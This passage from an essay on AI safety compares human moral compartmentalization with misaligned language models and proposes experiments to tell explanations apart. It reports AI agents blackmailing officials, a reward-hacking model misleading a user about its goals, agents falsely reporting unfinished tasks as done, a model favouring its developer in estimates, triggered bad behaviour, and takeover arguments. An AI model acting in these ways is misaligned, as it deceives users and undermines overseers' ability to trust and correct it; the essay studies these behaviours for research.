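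Training a model to help with harmful requests may also make it behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic trains some models for internal use that answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure their capabilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours that these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended. He thinks a model trained to help with all kinds of wrongdoing probably acquires a somewhat bad disposition in general. A human functionary who carries out any order, by contrast, might still be kind when nobody is giving him one.

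### Would the human explanations work for a model?

Each explanation of human compartmentalization suggests something researchers could look for in a model. Most of these comparisons are inferences, and few people seem to have tested them directly.

A second self is more plausible in a model than it was in the Auschwitz doctors. Models can learn to change their behavior completely when they see a random string, and Evans describes the result as two characters with the same name, which he considers a real difference from humans. To distinguish this from Waller's single changed self, researchers could compare the fine-tuned model with the original when no cue is present. If the first self is intact, the two models should behave identically. The fish-recipe version of GPT-4o passed one such test, answering questions about common misconceptions as accurately as the original. A tool that describes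 a model's internal state in words might also help. Evans has some hope that it could show when a bad character is active, but less hope that it could find a dormant one.

Moral disengagement requires a standard that the model applies elsewhere and an excuse for not applying it in one case. Anthropic came close to testing for this when it reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the repository was real, which made it harder to believe the excuse that it wasn't. Researchers could also delete the excuse from the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If it did the same harm just as often, the written excuse was probably not the cause, though an unwritten one might still be. They would also need to check that the model does not excuse unrelated wrongs as readily.

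Researchers could test for role morality by repeating the army medic experiment with a language model. They would describe the same decision, with the same facts and people, but tell the model in one version that it was a company's lawyer and in another that it was a family friend. They could then keep the role the same and change the pressures. If the agents that blackmailed officials would have done so in any role, the conflict between their goals explains more of their behavior than the role does.

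A model with a parochial moral code would harm outsiders more readily than insiders. Evans told Qureshi about a possible hint of this in Claude. When a user asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This favours Anthropic, Claude's developer, over the user. However, it may only reflect how Claude's training text discusses Anthropic, and a biased estimate is much less serious than leaving outsiders unprotected. A better test would give a model the same chance to deceive its developer, a rival company, a user and another copy of itself.

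Licensing is the least promising of the human explanations. The evidence for it in people is weak, and a model without stored memories starts each conversation with no past good deeds that could license bad ones. Within one conversation, the persona theory predicts the opposite of licensing, since a character who has just been honest is more likely to be honest again. Researchers could easily test this by tempting a model to cheat in every conversation, after first giving it a chance to be generous in a randomly chosen half.

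Concealment requires the model to respond to whether anyone is watching. The reward-hacking Claude model that misled a user about its goals is a probable example. Evans compares this to a job applicant feigning excitement about a company. Conditional misalignment is different, in that the fish-recipe model responds to the subject of fishing whether or not it is being tested. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same question and varying only the signs that the model is being tested.

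False reports are harder to classify. The agentic survey describes a two-week trial in which agents with email and lasting memories sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the work look less complete than it is, so reports that nearly always err in the agent's favour would be evidence of something worse than honest mistakes.

### What if the motives are not human at all?

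All of these comparisons assume that a model's motives are at least roughly like a person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out their argument as follows. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. The world such an AI most wants would be worthless by human standards. A superintelligent AI could take over and bring that world about, so building one leads to disaster.

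If the first step is right, we can learn little from biographies of camp officers and spies about where a model will misbehave. A model with a jumble of drives could behave well in every setting its developers had tested and badly in others, and human lives would not help us predict which ones.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that AI motives are so alien. Models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, and these concepts can then shape their motives. Evolution could not shape human motives this way, because early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness. When current models misbehave, it is mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. And people who count every bizarre incident as evidence that AI is alien should count the far more common uneventful behaviour as evidence against it. He still finds it plausible that the motives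 are quite strange underneath, partly because researchers have recorded some eerie reasoning by models.

In studies of conditional misalignment, models give bad answers that are recognisably human, such as praise for Nazis or a plan to steal cargo, but the conditions that trigger these answers, such as a change of format, often are not. Human evidence may therefore be more useful for predicting what a misaligned model will do than when it will do it.

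Evans currently guesses that little of a model's agency exists outside its personas. When a model does something sophisticated, he thinks it makes sense to treat the assistant character as the one doing it, not an alien mind behind the character. He allows one possible exception, which is that the drive to get a high score may not be fully part of the character, so that the assistant in some sense "finds itself" cheating. If so, a model could have a sincerely decent persona and still cheat wherever there was a score to gain. Its behavior would look like that of an otherwise honest man who falsifies his accounts, but we could explain it without assuming an excuse or a second character.

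Carlsmith, writing when he was about to join Anthropic, thinks an AI with alien motives could still be safe. He would not trust one to run the world, but he thinks developers should aim for the more modest goal of an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, for example by seizing power. An image classifier can identify cats reliably enough to be useful even though it makes mistakes no human would. He concedes that strange motives are harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to refuse power.

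Human-like motives would not guarantee that refusal either. A model that faithfully copied a conscientious official might run something like Robodebt, and one that copied an SS judge might be incorruptible and still see nothing wrong with mass murder. On Carlsmith's standard, the importance of a confined fault depends mainly on what the model can do in the setting where the fault appears. A model that gives bad advice to bored fishermen can do some harm, but the same rate of misbehaviour would be far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers.
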